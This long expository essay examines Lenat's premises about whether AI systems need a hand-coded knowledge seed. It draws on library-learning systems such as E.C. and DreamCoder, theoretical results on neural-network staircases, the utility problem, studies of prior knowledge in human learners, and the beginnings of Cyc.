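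Even an incomplete set of easier tasks helps a lot. Suppose the learner has an easier task for only the first half of the eight-symbol program. Once it solves that task, its library has eleven entries, and the hard program is five entries long: the stored half followed by four of the original symbols. There are 11⁵ = 161,051 candidates of that length, and the search for the first half brings the total to about 171,000 trials.

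This assumes that easier tasks exist, that they share parts with the hard one, and that the learner can solve them by brute force. If the easiest task needed eight symbols, the learner would again need 100 million trials. The learner must also store the right parts. An easy task often has several solutions, and some don't contain the part that the hard task needs.

### The E.C. algorithm

Dechter and colleagues tested the idea with an algorithm called E.C., for exploration and compression. It starts with a small library of basic operations, each with a probability, and a set of tasks that it can only pass or fail. Each round has four steps.

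1. E.C. lists the most probable programs that it can write with its current library, up to a fixed number such as 10,000.
2. It tries every program on every task and keeps the ones that solve something.
3. Where a task has several solutions, it picks the ones that have the most parts in common with the solutions to other tasks.
4. It adds the repeated parts to the library and resets every entry's probability to reflect how often the solutions use it.

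The third step determines what E.C. learns. Suppose the tasks are to produce the numbers 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64. E.C. could write the first as 4 × 4, or it could build a squaring function and apply it to 4. It compares the two styles by counting the distinct parts across all the solutions, and fewer is better. For a single square, plain multiplication has four parts and the squaring function has seven. Each further square adds three parts in the first style and two in the second, so the totals are equal at four squares. At five, the squaring function has 15 parts and multiplication has 16. A learner that has solved only one or two of these tasks therefore gains nothing by forming the general concept.

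In the first experiment the tasks were 1,000 polynomials of degree two or less, such as 3x² + 2x + 7. The starting library held 0, 1, addition, multiplication and four operations for combining functions. A program solved a task if it gave the right value for every whole number from 0 to 9. Trying 10,000 programs a round, E.C. solved nearly all the tasks within 15 rounds. When Dechter and colleagues tried the same number of programs, 150,000, using only the starting library, they solved 27 tasks. The improvement came from the functions E.C. had stored along the way, such as ones that add 1 or 2 and ones that multiply a result by x.

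Dechter and colleagues then removed easy tasks. Removing either the constant functions or the 90 linear ones made no difference, but removing both caused a sharp drop in performance. Performance dropped again when they kept only quadratics with no zero coefficients. When they required every coefficient to be at least 2, none of E.C.'s first 10,000 programs solved any task. E.C. therefore had no solutions to compress, and the second round could only repeat the first.

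The second experiment used logic circuits. The starting library's only logical operation was NAND, which gives "false" only when both its inputs are true and is enough to build any other logic circuit. When the tasks came from 1,000 random circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, E.C. rediscovered all three gates. It did worse when the tasks were all 272 truth tables with up to three inputs, which share no such underlying design. Most of the ten runs got stuck at around half the tasks, though several did better. E.C. searches only programs that resemble its earlier successes, so it can stall much as AM did. Dechter and colleagues point out that people sometimes notice they are stuck and invent easier problems for themselves.

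These experiments support the second premise, because E.C. learned only from its successes and so couldn't start learning until it had solved some tasks. They are also evidence against Lenat's view that a learner must start with an enormous amount of knowledge, at least in small formal subjects, since E.C. began with eight operations. But people chose the tasks, and a set of problems well ordered by difficulty replaces some of the knowledge that Lenat wanted to write in by hand.

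### DreamCoder and later work on libraries

E.C. can miss what two programs have in common when they are written differently. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number may share little text, although both apply a function to each item. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor to E.C. that rewrites its solutions in many equivalent forms before looking for common parts. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these two programs, and DreamCoder stores them in a compact form that it can search in minutes. It finds the shared operation, which programmers call "map", and adds it to the library.

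DreamCoder also trains a neural network to look at a task and predict which library entries its solution will use. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step (10 in the earlier example) and depth is the length of the program (8 in that example). A bigger library reduces depth but adds breadth, and the network reduces breadth again by ruling out unlikely entries. On two sets of tasks, drawing pictures and planning block towers, DreamCoder learned to solve nearly all the test problems, while versions without either the network or the growing library solved no more than 60 per cent.

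DreamCoder's program for sorting a list shows how much stored parts can shorten a search. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest item, then used that to find the nth largest. After six rounds, it took under ten minutes to find a program with five function calls that sorts a list by taking the largest item, then the second largest, and so on. Written with only the starting operations, the same program has 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards.

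A hundred or so tasks are too few to train a neural network, so DreamCoder generates more in a phase that Ellis and colleagues call dreaming. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to produce new problems, solves these and trains the network on the solutions. At first the problems are of little use, because random programs built from a few basic drawing operations mostly produce simple line segments. After twenty rounds the library contains routines for polygons, spirals and symmetrical patterns, and random combinations of these make much better training problems. A near-empty learner therefore learns little from the problems it generates, for the same reason that it learns little from attempting the problems it is given.

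Ellis and colleagues also tried starting DreamCoder with very little. They gave it arithmetic, some general list operations and numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned 93 per cent of them in eight rounds, after working out the basic operations on vectors. In another test it started with a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and 20 beginners' programming exercises. It solved all 20 and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of processor time. They concluded that learning so much from so little is probably not the best route to artificial intelligence, and that designers should build in rich, general-purpose knowledge at the start. That is close to Lenat's view, although a year of processor time is very little by the standards of modern AI.

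More recent systems store other kinds of knowledge. *VeriBase* (2026) extends library learning to theorems about software, and describes two earlier systems, LEGO-Prover and DreamProver, that build up reusable lemmas for mathematical proofs. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, an agent that uses a large language model to write its own abstract descriptions of actions and adds to them as it moves through a series of environments. It needs a few small example descriptions because current language models have trouble choosing the right level of detail on their own. TheoryCoder-2 is not a near-empty learner, since its language model has already learned a great deal from human text. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how a near-empty learner could begin.

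Other researchers have studied how to choose what to store. E.C. and DreamCoder compress solutions to a known set of tasks, but people usually have to decide what is worth remembering before they know what they will need it for. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people do this when future tasks are uncertain. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) drops the requirement that the learner solve some tasks first. It examines whether any library exists in which every task has a solution, and proves that an algorithm can always answer this question for certain versions of the problem. In principle, this avoids E.C.'s trouble with tasks that are all too hard at the start, though the algorithm could still take far too long to run.

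### Finding an order in unordered lessons

E.C. tries every task each round and solves what it can, without being told which to attempt first. Utgoff and Stracuzzi (2002) had earlier taken this approach in *Many-Layered Learning*, using a network of very simple units. Their term for what a learner could readily learn next was the "frontier of receptivity", which means the same as the fringe.

The main example comes from the card game solitaire. The learner sees two cards, each labelled only with a number from 0 to 51, and has to say whether one may go on top of the other. One of the two rules requires suits of different colours and ranks that differ by one. A single unit can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, or check whether such a sum passes a threshold, so no unit can get from raw card numbers to the rule in one step. The learner needs intermediate concepts such as suit, colour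 and rank.

When Utgoff and Stracuzzi taught these concepts layer by layer and gave each new unit access to everything learned before, training took 42 seconds. They then wrote an algorithm called STL, for "stream to layers", that is taught all the concepts at once. Every example comes with the right answer for each concept, from "this card is a spade" to the final rule. STL creates and trains a unit for each concept. If a unit answers correctly for long enough, STL treats its concept as learned. If a unit still fails after plenty of examples, STL connects it to all the concepts learned so far and trains it again. It later removes connections that prove unnecessary.

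STL learned everything in 8 minutes and 39 seconds, about twelve times as long as the ordered lessons took on the same computer. The comparison is rough because the two procedures differ in other ways, but it suggests that a good order saves time without being essential. STL also found a different order from the one its designers intended. They had supplied concepts such as "the number is below 26" to help it learn the suits. STL learned spades directly from the card numbers, then hearts as the cards below 26 that are not spades.

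The circuit beginner has a much harder problem than STL because she finds out only whether the finished device works, whereas STL gets the right answer for every intermediate concept on every example. Utgoff and Stracuzzi acknowledge that these answers gave STL an advantage over the ordinary neural networks they tried, which failed at the card task when built with more than two hidden layers. Their experiment shows that a learner can work out the order of the steps if someone has identified them first.

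### Staircases for neural networks

Engineers now routinely train networks with many layers and no labels for the intermediate concepts. But a network's success in learning a task can still depend on whether the task contains easier steps. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and their co-authors have proved this for a simple family of problems.

Suppose a network receives many inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and has to learn either the product x₁x₂x₃ or the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both functions depend on the same three inputs, and the network has to discover which three. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections in whatever direction reduces its error. For the product, there is almost no such direction at the start. Even a network that has found x₁ and x₂ can predict the product no better than before, because x₃ is equally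 likely to keep or reverse the sign of x₁x₂. The sum is easier to learn because it contains x₁ by itself, so the network reduces its error as soon as it finds x₁. It then has to find only one new input to get x₁x₂, and one more to get x₁x₂x₃.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, on two functions of 30 inputs. One was a ten-term sum of this type, and the other was the product of ten of the inputs. The network learned the sum almost perfectly, picking up its terms from shortest to longest, but learned nothing about the product. The paper's theorem guarantees learning in polynomial time for any function in which each term of two or more inputs extends another term by a single input. However, the theorem applies to networks with sparse random connections, trained one layer at a time by an unusual variant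 of gradient descent.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) later proved a stronger result for a more standard method in *The merged-staircase property*. They asked which functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs. They proved that the network can learn a function this way only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, but the product x₁x₂x₃ alone does not. They also proved that the condition is nearly sufficient, as it guarantees learning for all but a vanishingly small set of coefficients. The proofs assume independent random inputs, a fixed number of relevant inputs, a very wide network and a single pass through the data.

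In the same paper, Abbe and colleagues showed that linear methods, which use a fixed set of features, need on the order of d³ examples to learn either function, so the easier terms don't help them. Intermediate steps therefore speed up only a learner that can build new features from those it has already found.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied functions with bigger gaps between their terms. They define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs the learner has to find at once when the terms are in the best possible order. For a leap of k ≥ 2, they conjecture that training on d inputs takes about dᵏ⁻¹ steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, the product of six of them has a leap of six and would need about 100⁵ steps, or 10 billion. Adding the product of the first three as a separate term would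 cut the leap to three and the steps to about 100², or 10,000. As in the search for programs, the largest single jump determines how long learning takes. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for one class of functions, with normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network and a modified training procedure, and offered experiments for the general case.

A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the lone product. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, and each example rules out roughly half of the remaining products. An algorithm designed for products can find the right one quickly by solving a set of linear equations. Gradient descent fails on the same examples because it doesn't assume that the answer is a product. Such an assumption is called an inductive bias. It is a kind of prior knowledge that makes a learner prefer some generalisations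 over others that fit the same data. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on the learning method, because examples that are nearly useless to one learner can be enough for another that has one more fact about the problem built in.

### When more knowledge slows the search

Storing more knowledge can make learning slower, because each stored entry adds to the combinations the learner has to search. Suppose the learner with twelve library entries also stores 1,000 that it will never need. The number of pairs rises from 144 to 1,012², or about a million. That is still far fewer than 100 million, and the library would need about 10,000 entries before it lost its whole advantage on this task. The unneeded entries do much more harm on other tasks. A program made of four of the original symbols was one of 10,000 candidates before the learner stored anything, and is now one of 1,012⁴,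 or about a trillion.

Researchers call this the utility problem and associate it above all with Steven Minton's work on PRODIGY, a planning program of the 1980s. PRODIGY learned rules about what to try next by explaining why its earlier choices had succeeded or failed. A rule saves time when it applies, but the program has to check whether it applies even when it doesn't. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton (1988) argued that learned knowledge is useful only if it saves more time in total than these checks take. PRODIGY therefore tracked both and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. According to a *Book Review* by Zito-Wolf (1991) of Minton's book on the system, it typically kept only about 20 per cent of its rules. With those it solved problems two to three times as fast as before, and nearly as fast as with rules written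 by hand.

Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures or from goals that interfered with each other, and few came from successes. This supports the second premise, although it looks like a counterexample. PRODIGY started with a complete and correct theory of each small world it worked in, so it could work out why a choice had failed and avoid every other choice with the same flaw. The circuit beginner has no theory to help her explain her failures. Zito-Wolf adds that the particular worlds Minton used may have favoured learning from failure over learning from success. PRODIGY also learned its best rules from the simplest problems, and Minton arranged its training problems in order of difficulty.

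Even correct knowledge can be harmful. In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, Markovitch and Scott studied a program that learned to find its way through a space of possible states. Most of what it learned was correct and came from similar problems, but this knowledge made the program slower. Deleting some of it at random sometimes improved the program's performance substantially.

STL had the same difficulty. Utgoff and Stracuzzi combined the card task with the unrelated task of recognising whether a ring of 25 switches had two or more separate groups switched on. STL could learn either task alone in a few minutes, but learning both together took five and a half hours, mainly because every unit had to find its relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones. Utgoff and Stracuzzi concluded that no method could work over a lifetime of learning if it treated all inputs as equally likely to matter.

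Their conclusion also points to the remedy, which is to give the entries unequal weights. Suppose the 1,000 useless entries together have a tenth of the probability and the twelve good ones share the rest equally. Each good entry then has a probability of 7.5 per cent. A pair of good entries has a probability of about 0.56 per cent, while a pair that includes a useless entry has less than 0.001 per cent. A learner that tries pairs in order of probability will therefore try all 144 pairs of good entries first, and will find the right one as soon as it would have without the useless entries. E.C. achieves this by resetting its probabilities each round, and DreamCoder's network adjusts them for each task. Stored knowledge therefore does little harm if the learner also knows when to use it, but a learner that is new to a subject has had few successes from which to estimate the weights.

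The utility problem has returned in agents built on large language models, which often keep libraries of written instructions called skills. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested an agent on simulated household tasks with libraries of different sizes. With a library of 1,000 skills, the agent scored 47.9 when the skills were written out in full and 72.1 when they were replaced with compressed descriptions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which performance fell sharply once a library passed roughly 64 to 128 skills.

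*Skill-Use* (2026) found a different pattern in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change after that, and the agents more often failed to use any skill than picked the wrong one. These libraries were too small to show whether a second drop follows. Missed skills are still a problem that the arithmetic of search leaves out, because it depends on the assumption that a learner with the right part in its library will eventually try it.

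## Whether knowing more makes learning faster

Lenat's third premise is that learning speeds up as knowledge grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum took a short version of it from Marvin Minsky: "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn." If this is true, a system with a large enough seed of knowledge will eventually learn quickly without further help; otherwise, people could hand-code knowledge for decades and the system would still learn as slowly as it did at the start.

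### The graph of 1987

A graph in the 1987 paper plots how fast a system can gain knowledge against how much it already knows. Each of its three curves represents one way of gaining knowledge.

The curve for hand-coding is almost level, because people enter facts at about the same speed no matter how many the system already has. Lenat and Feigenbaum weren't sure whether it slopes slightly up or down. Finding related entries takes longer in a larger knowledge base, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of its size. But a larger base is more likely to contain a similar entry that a person can copy and edit.

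Learning through language, by reading or talking with people, is slow for a system that knows too little to understand what it reads. Once the system is fluent, learning this way is faster than rediscovering everything. The curves for learning through language and for hand-coding both fall to zero at a vertical line marked F, the frontier of human knowledge, past which no person or text can supply the next piece.

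The third curve is for discovery, which is how AM and Eurisko learned. It starts nearly flat and gets steeper as the system knows more. It is the only curve that continues past F, though Lenat and Feigenbaum left open whether it would rise or fall from there.

They derived a three-decade research programme from the graph, in which people would first hand-code a broad knowledge base, and the system would then read and later do research of its own. They said that only building such a system would reveal the true shapes of the curves, which were predictions. The main quantity to find was the crossover, the point at which a system gains knowledge faster by learning than by hand-coding. Lenat later gave dates for Cyc's crossover.

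The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that discovery would keep accelerating. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that on a difficult task, each added piece of knowledge is worth more than the last only until the system is as good as a competent practitioner. Later pieces mostly deal with rare cases and are worth less. If learning is a task like any other, as they also held, the learning curve should flatten too, at least within one subject. It could keep rising only if the learner kept moving into new subjects and its knowledge of the old ones helped.

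Their best example of the power of knowledge also suggests that "amount known" is a crude measure. Dendral, an early expert system, worked out the structure of chemical compounds. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N had 42,867,912 possible structures in three-dimensional space. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to about 14.7 million, and rules of thumb about mass spectra cut it to 1.28 million. Adding first principles of chemistry removed only a sixth of those, but rules about nuclear magnetic resonance then removed all but one. A graph with one axis for knowledge can't show how much sets of rules differ in the search they save.

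### How the crossover depends on the shape of the curve

Much depends on exactly how the rate of learning rises with knowledge, as simple arithmetic shows. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

Suppose people add r items a year to a system by hand, while a system that knows K items and learns by itself adds aK items a year, in proportion to what it knows. Learning by itself is faster than adding items by hand once K exceeds r/a. If r is 100,000 and a is 0.1, that happens at a million items.

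If the system starts with 10,000 items, people need 990,000 ÷ 100,000, or about 10 years, to bring it to a million. Learning by itself, the system grows exponentially and takes ln(100) ÷ 0.1, or about 46 years, to multiply its knowledge by 100. Learning becomes faster than hand-coding after the crossover at a million items. The next hundredfold increase takes the system another 46 years, whereas people would need 990. If only one method can run at a time, the fastest plan is to hand-code up to the crossover and then let the system learn, as Lenat proposed.

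But the premise is only that the rate rises with K, which it could do in many ways. The table compares several of them, along with a case in which the rate falls because the learner makes the easy discoveries first. Each rate is scaled to equal the rate of hand-coding at a million items.

| Rate of gaining items | Items a year at K = 10,000 | Years from 10,000 to 1 million | Years from 1 million to 100 million |
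|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (hand-coding) | 100,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Proportional to K² | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Proportional to K | 1,000 | 46 | 46 |
| Proportional to √K | 10,000 | 18 | 180 |
| Proportional to 1/K | 10 million | 5 | 50,000 |

If the rate grows as K squared, the case for hand-coding is very strong, because a system left to itself would need nearly a thousand years to learn what people could hand-code in ten. After the crossover, the formula makes the system's knowledge infinite within about ten years, so no real learner could follow this rule for long.

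If the rate grows as the square root of K, the premise is still true, but it supports Lenat's plan much less strongly. The system reaches a million items by itself in 18 years, so ten years of hand-coding would save only eight. If the rate falls as K rises, the order of Lenat's plan should be reversed, with the system learning by itself first and people adding the rest by hand once discoveries become too hard to make.

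Learning could also speed up at first and slow down later. Suppose the system can discover at most N items, and its rate is aK(1 − K/N). The rate peaks at aN/4, when the system has found half of them. With the same values of r and a, learning reaches the speed of hand-coding only if N is at least 4 million.

The constant a matters as well as the shape. It depends partly on how many attempts the learner makes in a year, and therefore on the speed of its computer. If the rate is proportional to K and a is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the system gets from 10,000 items to a million in about nine years, slightly sooner than people could get it there. Under the K² rule, the system would have to be about a hundred times faster to do the same. So a fast enough learner may not need a seed, even if it accelerates as Lenat expected.

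### Final scores and gains in people

Nobody has measured these curves for a machine over a range nearly this wide. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people, often starting from Ausubel's claim that what a learner already knows is the most important influence on learning. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 8,776 results from 493 studies of about 126,000 people, whose average age was 11.

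What people knew about a subject before a period of learning correlated strongly, at 0.53, with what they knew afterwards. This does not by itself show that knowledge helps people learn, though many researchers had treated such results as evidence that it does. The correlation would be high even if nobody had learned anything, because those who knew more at the start would still know more at the end. Equal gains also preserve the gap. A pupil who goes from 80 to 90 on a test finishes far ahead of one who goes from 20 to 30, though both have gained ten points.

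The third premise is about gains, which far fewer studies reported. In 50 that did, prior knowledge correlated with the number of points gained at −0.26, so people who knew more tended to gain *less*. This is partly an effect of the tests, because a pupil who starts at 80 out of 100 can't gain more than 20. Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore also looked at normalised gains, which measure how much of the possible improvement a learner achieves. Going from 80 to 90 and going from 0 to 50 both count as half. Across 69 studies, the correlation with normalised gains was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This measure is flawed too, since the learner who went from 0 to 50 gained five times as many points, but neither measure supports the premise.

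Prior knowledge may still affect learning even though the average correlation is near zero. The correlations varied so much that a new study could plausibly find one anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. People who knew more gained more when the teaching included written material, with a correlation of 0.22, compared with −0.19 when it didn't. More demanding lessons also favoured them. The result for written material fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that readers have to supply much of what a text leaves out. But these comparisons were exploratory, and the studies differed in other ways too.

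Simonsmeier and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge has good and bad effects that often cancel out. It directs a learner's attention and lets her group new facts into larger units that are easier to remember. It can also interfere, even when it is correct. For example, children who have practised whole numbers until using them is automatic can find fractions harder, because fractions look similar but behave differently. *When Prior Knowledge Helps, and When It Doesn't* describes a 2025 review by Schneider and Simonsmeier that covers 16 such effects, from attention to motivation.

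Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, adds that knowledge must be active in the learner's mind before it can affect learning. Language-model agents have a similar problem when they have a suitable skill but never use it.

Correlations also don't show whether knowing more causes pupils to learn more, since interested pupils may do both. Simonsmeier and colleagues found nine randomised trials in which some participants received between 5 minutes and 3 hours of extra teaching before everyone had the same lesson. The extra teaching raised final scores, with an average correlation of 0.39. But none of these trials provided a measure of gains, so the participants who received extra teaching may simply have kept their head start.

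In three other experiments, psychologists tested students on football and cooking, then taught them invented facts about both so that nobody could already know them. Students who knew more about football learned more of the football facts but not more of the cooking facts, and the reverse was true for students who knew more about cooking. The effect therefore doesn't seem to come from some students being better at learning in general, though students may have been more interested in the subject they knew more about. The results for people are mixed, but if knowing more made learning much faster in general, the effect would probably have shown up more clearly.

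### Starting points and learning rates

Tests before and after a course give only two points on a learning curve, whereas educational software records every attempt. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues used such records to study how students improve as they practise a skill. They reported that students differ greatly in how much they know when they start but very little in how fast they improve, and called this similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity".

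*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) explains the method used by Koedinger's group and reanalyses the group's data. The data cover 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computing. Koedinger's group fitted a model in which each student has a starting level and a slope. The slope is the amount each practice attempt adds to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.

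The typical student got about 65 per cent of first attempts right and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80 per cent. Students at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, while those at the 75th needed about 4. Students at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed 8 attempts, and those at the 75th needed 7. If knowing more made students learn much faster, such large differences in starting knowledge should have made learning rates differ widely too.

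Two other studies support this. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of a mathematics tutoring program. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* comes closer to testing the premise, using over 612,000 interactions with an online college chemistry course. Students who were weaker in mathematics started lower on topics that required a lot of it, but learned them at nearly the same rate as other students.

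Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, raises a serious objection that the model ignores anything students learn from the lesson before the first practice problem. One student may understand most of the lesson and need only a few problems, while another understands little and needs many, and the model can still give them the same learning rate. Prior knowledge might help mostly during the lesson, in which case the model would count its effect as a higher starting point rather than a faster learning rate.

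Lee and colleagues found another problem, which is that the model fitted a straight line to all of a student's attempts at a skill, whether there were a handful or several hundred. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent. One likely reason is that people improve fastest at the beginning, so a line through a hundred attempts is flatter than a line through ten. Another is that tutoring programs move students on once they master a skill, so slower learners have longer records.

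In a rough calculation from their medians, a student one standard deviation above the average slope learns about 1.8 times as fast as one equally far below it when all the data are used, and about 2.5 times as fast when only the first ten attempts are used. So students' learning rates vary more than the original claim implied. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether students who know more learn faster, and the chemistry results suggest that they may not.

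### Why children's word learning speeds up

Young children look like a better example of what Lenat had in mind. They learn their first words slowly, then learn much faster in their second year. Many psychologists have explained this by saying that the first words help children learn later ones. For example, if there is a cup and one other object on the table, a child who knows the word "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object.

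*Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that learning would speed up even if known words didn't help with new ones. In its simulation, a learner has 10,000 words to learn. Each word gains one point at every time step, and the learner knows it once its points reach that word's threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 4,000, so a few words are easy and most are moderately difficult. The learner never gets better at learning, but the number of words it learns per step rises for the first half of the simulation.

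To see why, suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. Only about 230 words have thresholds below 2,000, so the learner acquires that many in the first 2,000 steps. Nearly 4,800 words have thresholds between 2,000 and 4,000, and the learner acquires them in the next 2,000 steps. It had been making progress on these words from the beginning, but the progress wasn't visible until the words crossed their thresholds.

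McMurray also tried a version in which each word learned makes the remaining words easier, and another in which it makes them harder. Learning accelerated in both. It also accelerated when McMurray based each word's difficulty on how often it appears in real English speech. McMurray concluded that acceleration is bound to occur whenever a learner works on many things at once and few of them are easy.

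These simulations show that the learning rate can rise with time spent rather than with knowledge, so acceleration alone is not evidence for the third premise. Known words may still help children learn new ones. The simulations also suggest that a learner may start slowly because most of its progress is still below the threshold, in which case it needs more time rather than a seed.

However, McMurray's learner has no fringe, because no word is a prerequisite for another and the learner makes progress on every word from the first step. This assumption may be reasonable for vocabulary, since a child hears thousands of words long before she can use them. It would be a poor assumption for AM, which could make no progress on prime numbers until it had divisors, or for a pupil who can't begin long division until she can subtract.

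### Learners who start with very little

Lenat could reply that all these people already knew an enormous amount. An eleven-year-old who scores zero on a chemistry test can still read, count, follow instructions and recognise a liquid, while AM and Eurisko could do almost none of this.

The reply is strong if the rate of learning depends on K, the total amount a learner knows. Suppose one child knows 500,000 things in total and another knows 550,000. The second child should learn 10 per cent faster if the rate is proportional to K, 21 per cent faster if it is proportional to K², and 5 per cent faster if it is proportional to √K. Differences this small would be hard to detect among the other differences between children. Classroom studies therefore can't distinguish these curves, and they don't measure how fast a learner with a hundredth of that knowledge would learn.

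The reply is weaker if the rate of learning depends on knowledge of the particular subject, which Lenat and Feigenbaum emphasised in their work on expert systems. Some pupils often know at least twice as much about a topic as others in the same class. If their rate of learning were proportional to that knowledge, they would gain at least twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the data on gains.

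Simonsmeier and colleagues propose a "knowledge threshold hypothesis" that would satisfy both sides. Pupils can't learn fractions without understanding whole numbers, but a moderate understanding may be enough, and a better one may add little. Schools usually teach fractions only to children who have passed that point. Prior knowledge could then be essential for learning even though differences in it within an ordinary classroom hardly matter.

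Research on reading gives some direct evidence of thresholds. Wang, Sabatini and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding and reading comprehension*, studied how well pupils decode, or turn written letters into words. About 38 per cent of the fifth-grade pupils in their sample and 19 per cent of the tenth-grade pupils fell below a certain level of decoding. These pupils made no progress in reading comprehension over the next three years, while their classmates did. This is probably the closest thing in these studies to Lenat and Feigenbaum's Catch 22, since pupils who can't read well also learn little from reading. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and whatever made decoding hard for these pupils may also have held back their comprehension.

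*How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* tested 3,534 high-school students on their background knowledge of ecology and then had them read passages on the topic. It found a threshold below which knowing more made little difference to how well students understood the passages, with a standardised slope of 0.18. Above the threshold, the slope was 0.81. The 1987 graph has a similar shape, nearly flat at the left edge and then rising, although this study measured understanding rather than learning.

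The reading results and the threshold hypothesis suggest an S-shaped curve, in which a little knowledge of a subject barely speeds learning, somewhat more speeds it greatly, and beyond a certain point further knowledge adds little. Lenat and Feigenbaum described a similar curve for performance on difficult tasks. No single study has traced the whole curve for learning, so it remains a conjecture. If it is right, a seed would help a machine that knows next to nothing, but a seed large enough to get the machine past the steep part of the curve would be enough, since more knowledge of the same subject would add little speed.

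Classroom studies might still understate how much knowledge speeds learning, because they give everyone the same lesson. A pupil with a longer fringe can still study only one thing at a time, so having twenty options instead of three doesn't make her learn seven times as fast. The extra options would help a learner that could work on all twenty at once, as a large research community or a program running on many computers can. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a million people couldn't cure cancer in a fraction of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and only a moderate number are worth doing at any one time. With that many workers, the length of the fringe limits the rate of learning, so each discovery that opens up several new experiments would speed up learning.

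## Supplying the first knowledge by hand: Cyc and its alternatives

The fourth premise of Lenat's argument is that a system's first large stock of knowledge must come from somewhere other than its own learning. Lenat thought people should enter it by hand. Alan Turing had considered this a generation earlier, but looked for another way because of the labour involved.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, guessed that a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of program and data, roughly half as many as an edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years (3,000 person-years) would write about 1.1 billion digits, provided they never threw anything away.

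Turing preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain would be easy to program because it contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. The plan saves less work if evolution has already built a good deal into the child's brain, as Lenat and Feigenbaum believed, because somebody then has to find out what is there. Turing also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, whose memory would consist largely of definitions and propositions. Cyc was closer to that design, except that its builders planned to write most of the propositions themselves.

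### Encoding what everybody knows

Cyc began in late 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned for a few researchers to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, choosing articles as different from each other as possible. From 1988 to 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the record for a similar article and editing it. The record for Britannia metal, for instance, could start as a copy of the record for pewter. Lenat and colleagues allowed one working day per paragraph, for a total of about 150 person-years.

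The first article they tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. They put the stated facts into a record with slots: coke is grey, hard and porous, consists mostly of carbon, and is what remains after heating bituminous coal without air. "Hard" needed more work, because coke is hard compared with other solid fuels but not compared with steel. They also moved each fact to the most general record for which it was true, so other entries could share it.

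Then the group wrote down what the article's author had assumed readers knew, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for use at another time or place, and that people run an industrial process only if they value the results more than what goes in. Each of these facts rested on others, and the group kept going until it reached everyday physics, economics and human motives.

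Even a short sentence could take a lot of work. "Grebes have small wings" might mean that the wings are small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds, or with the rest of a grebe's body. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings and created a separate kind of slot for each. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds.

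The team soon decided that the unstated assumptions mattered more than the articles. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such facts rarely appear in print because every reader knows them.

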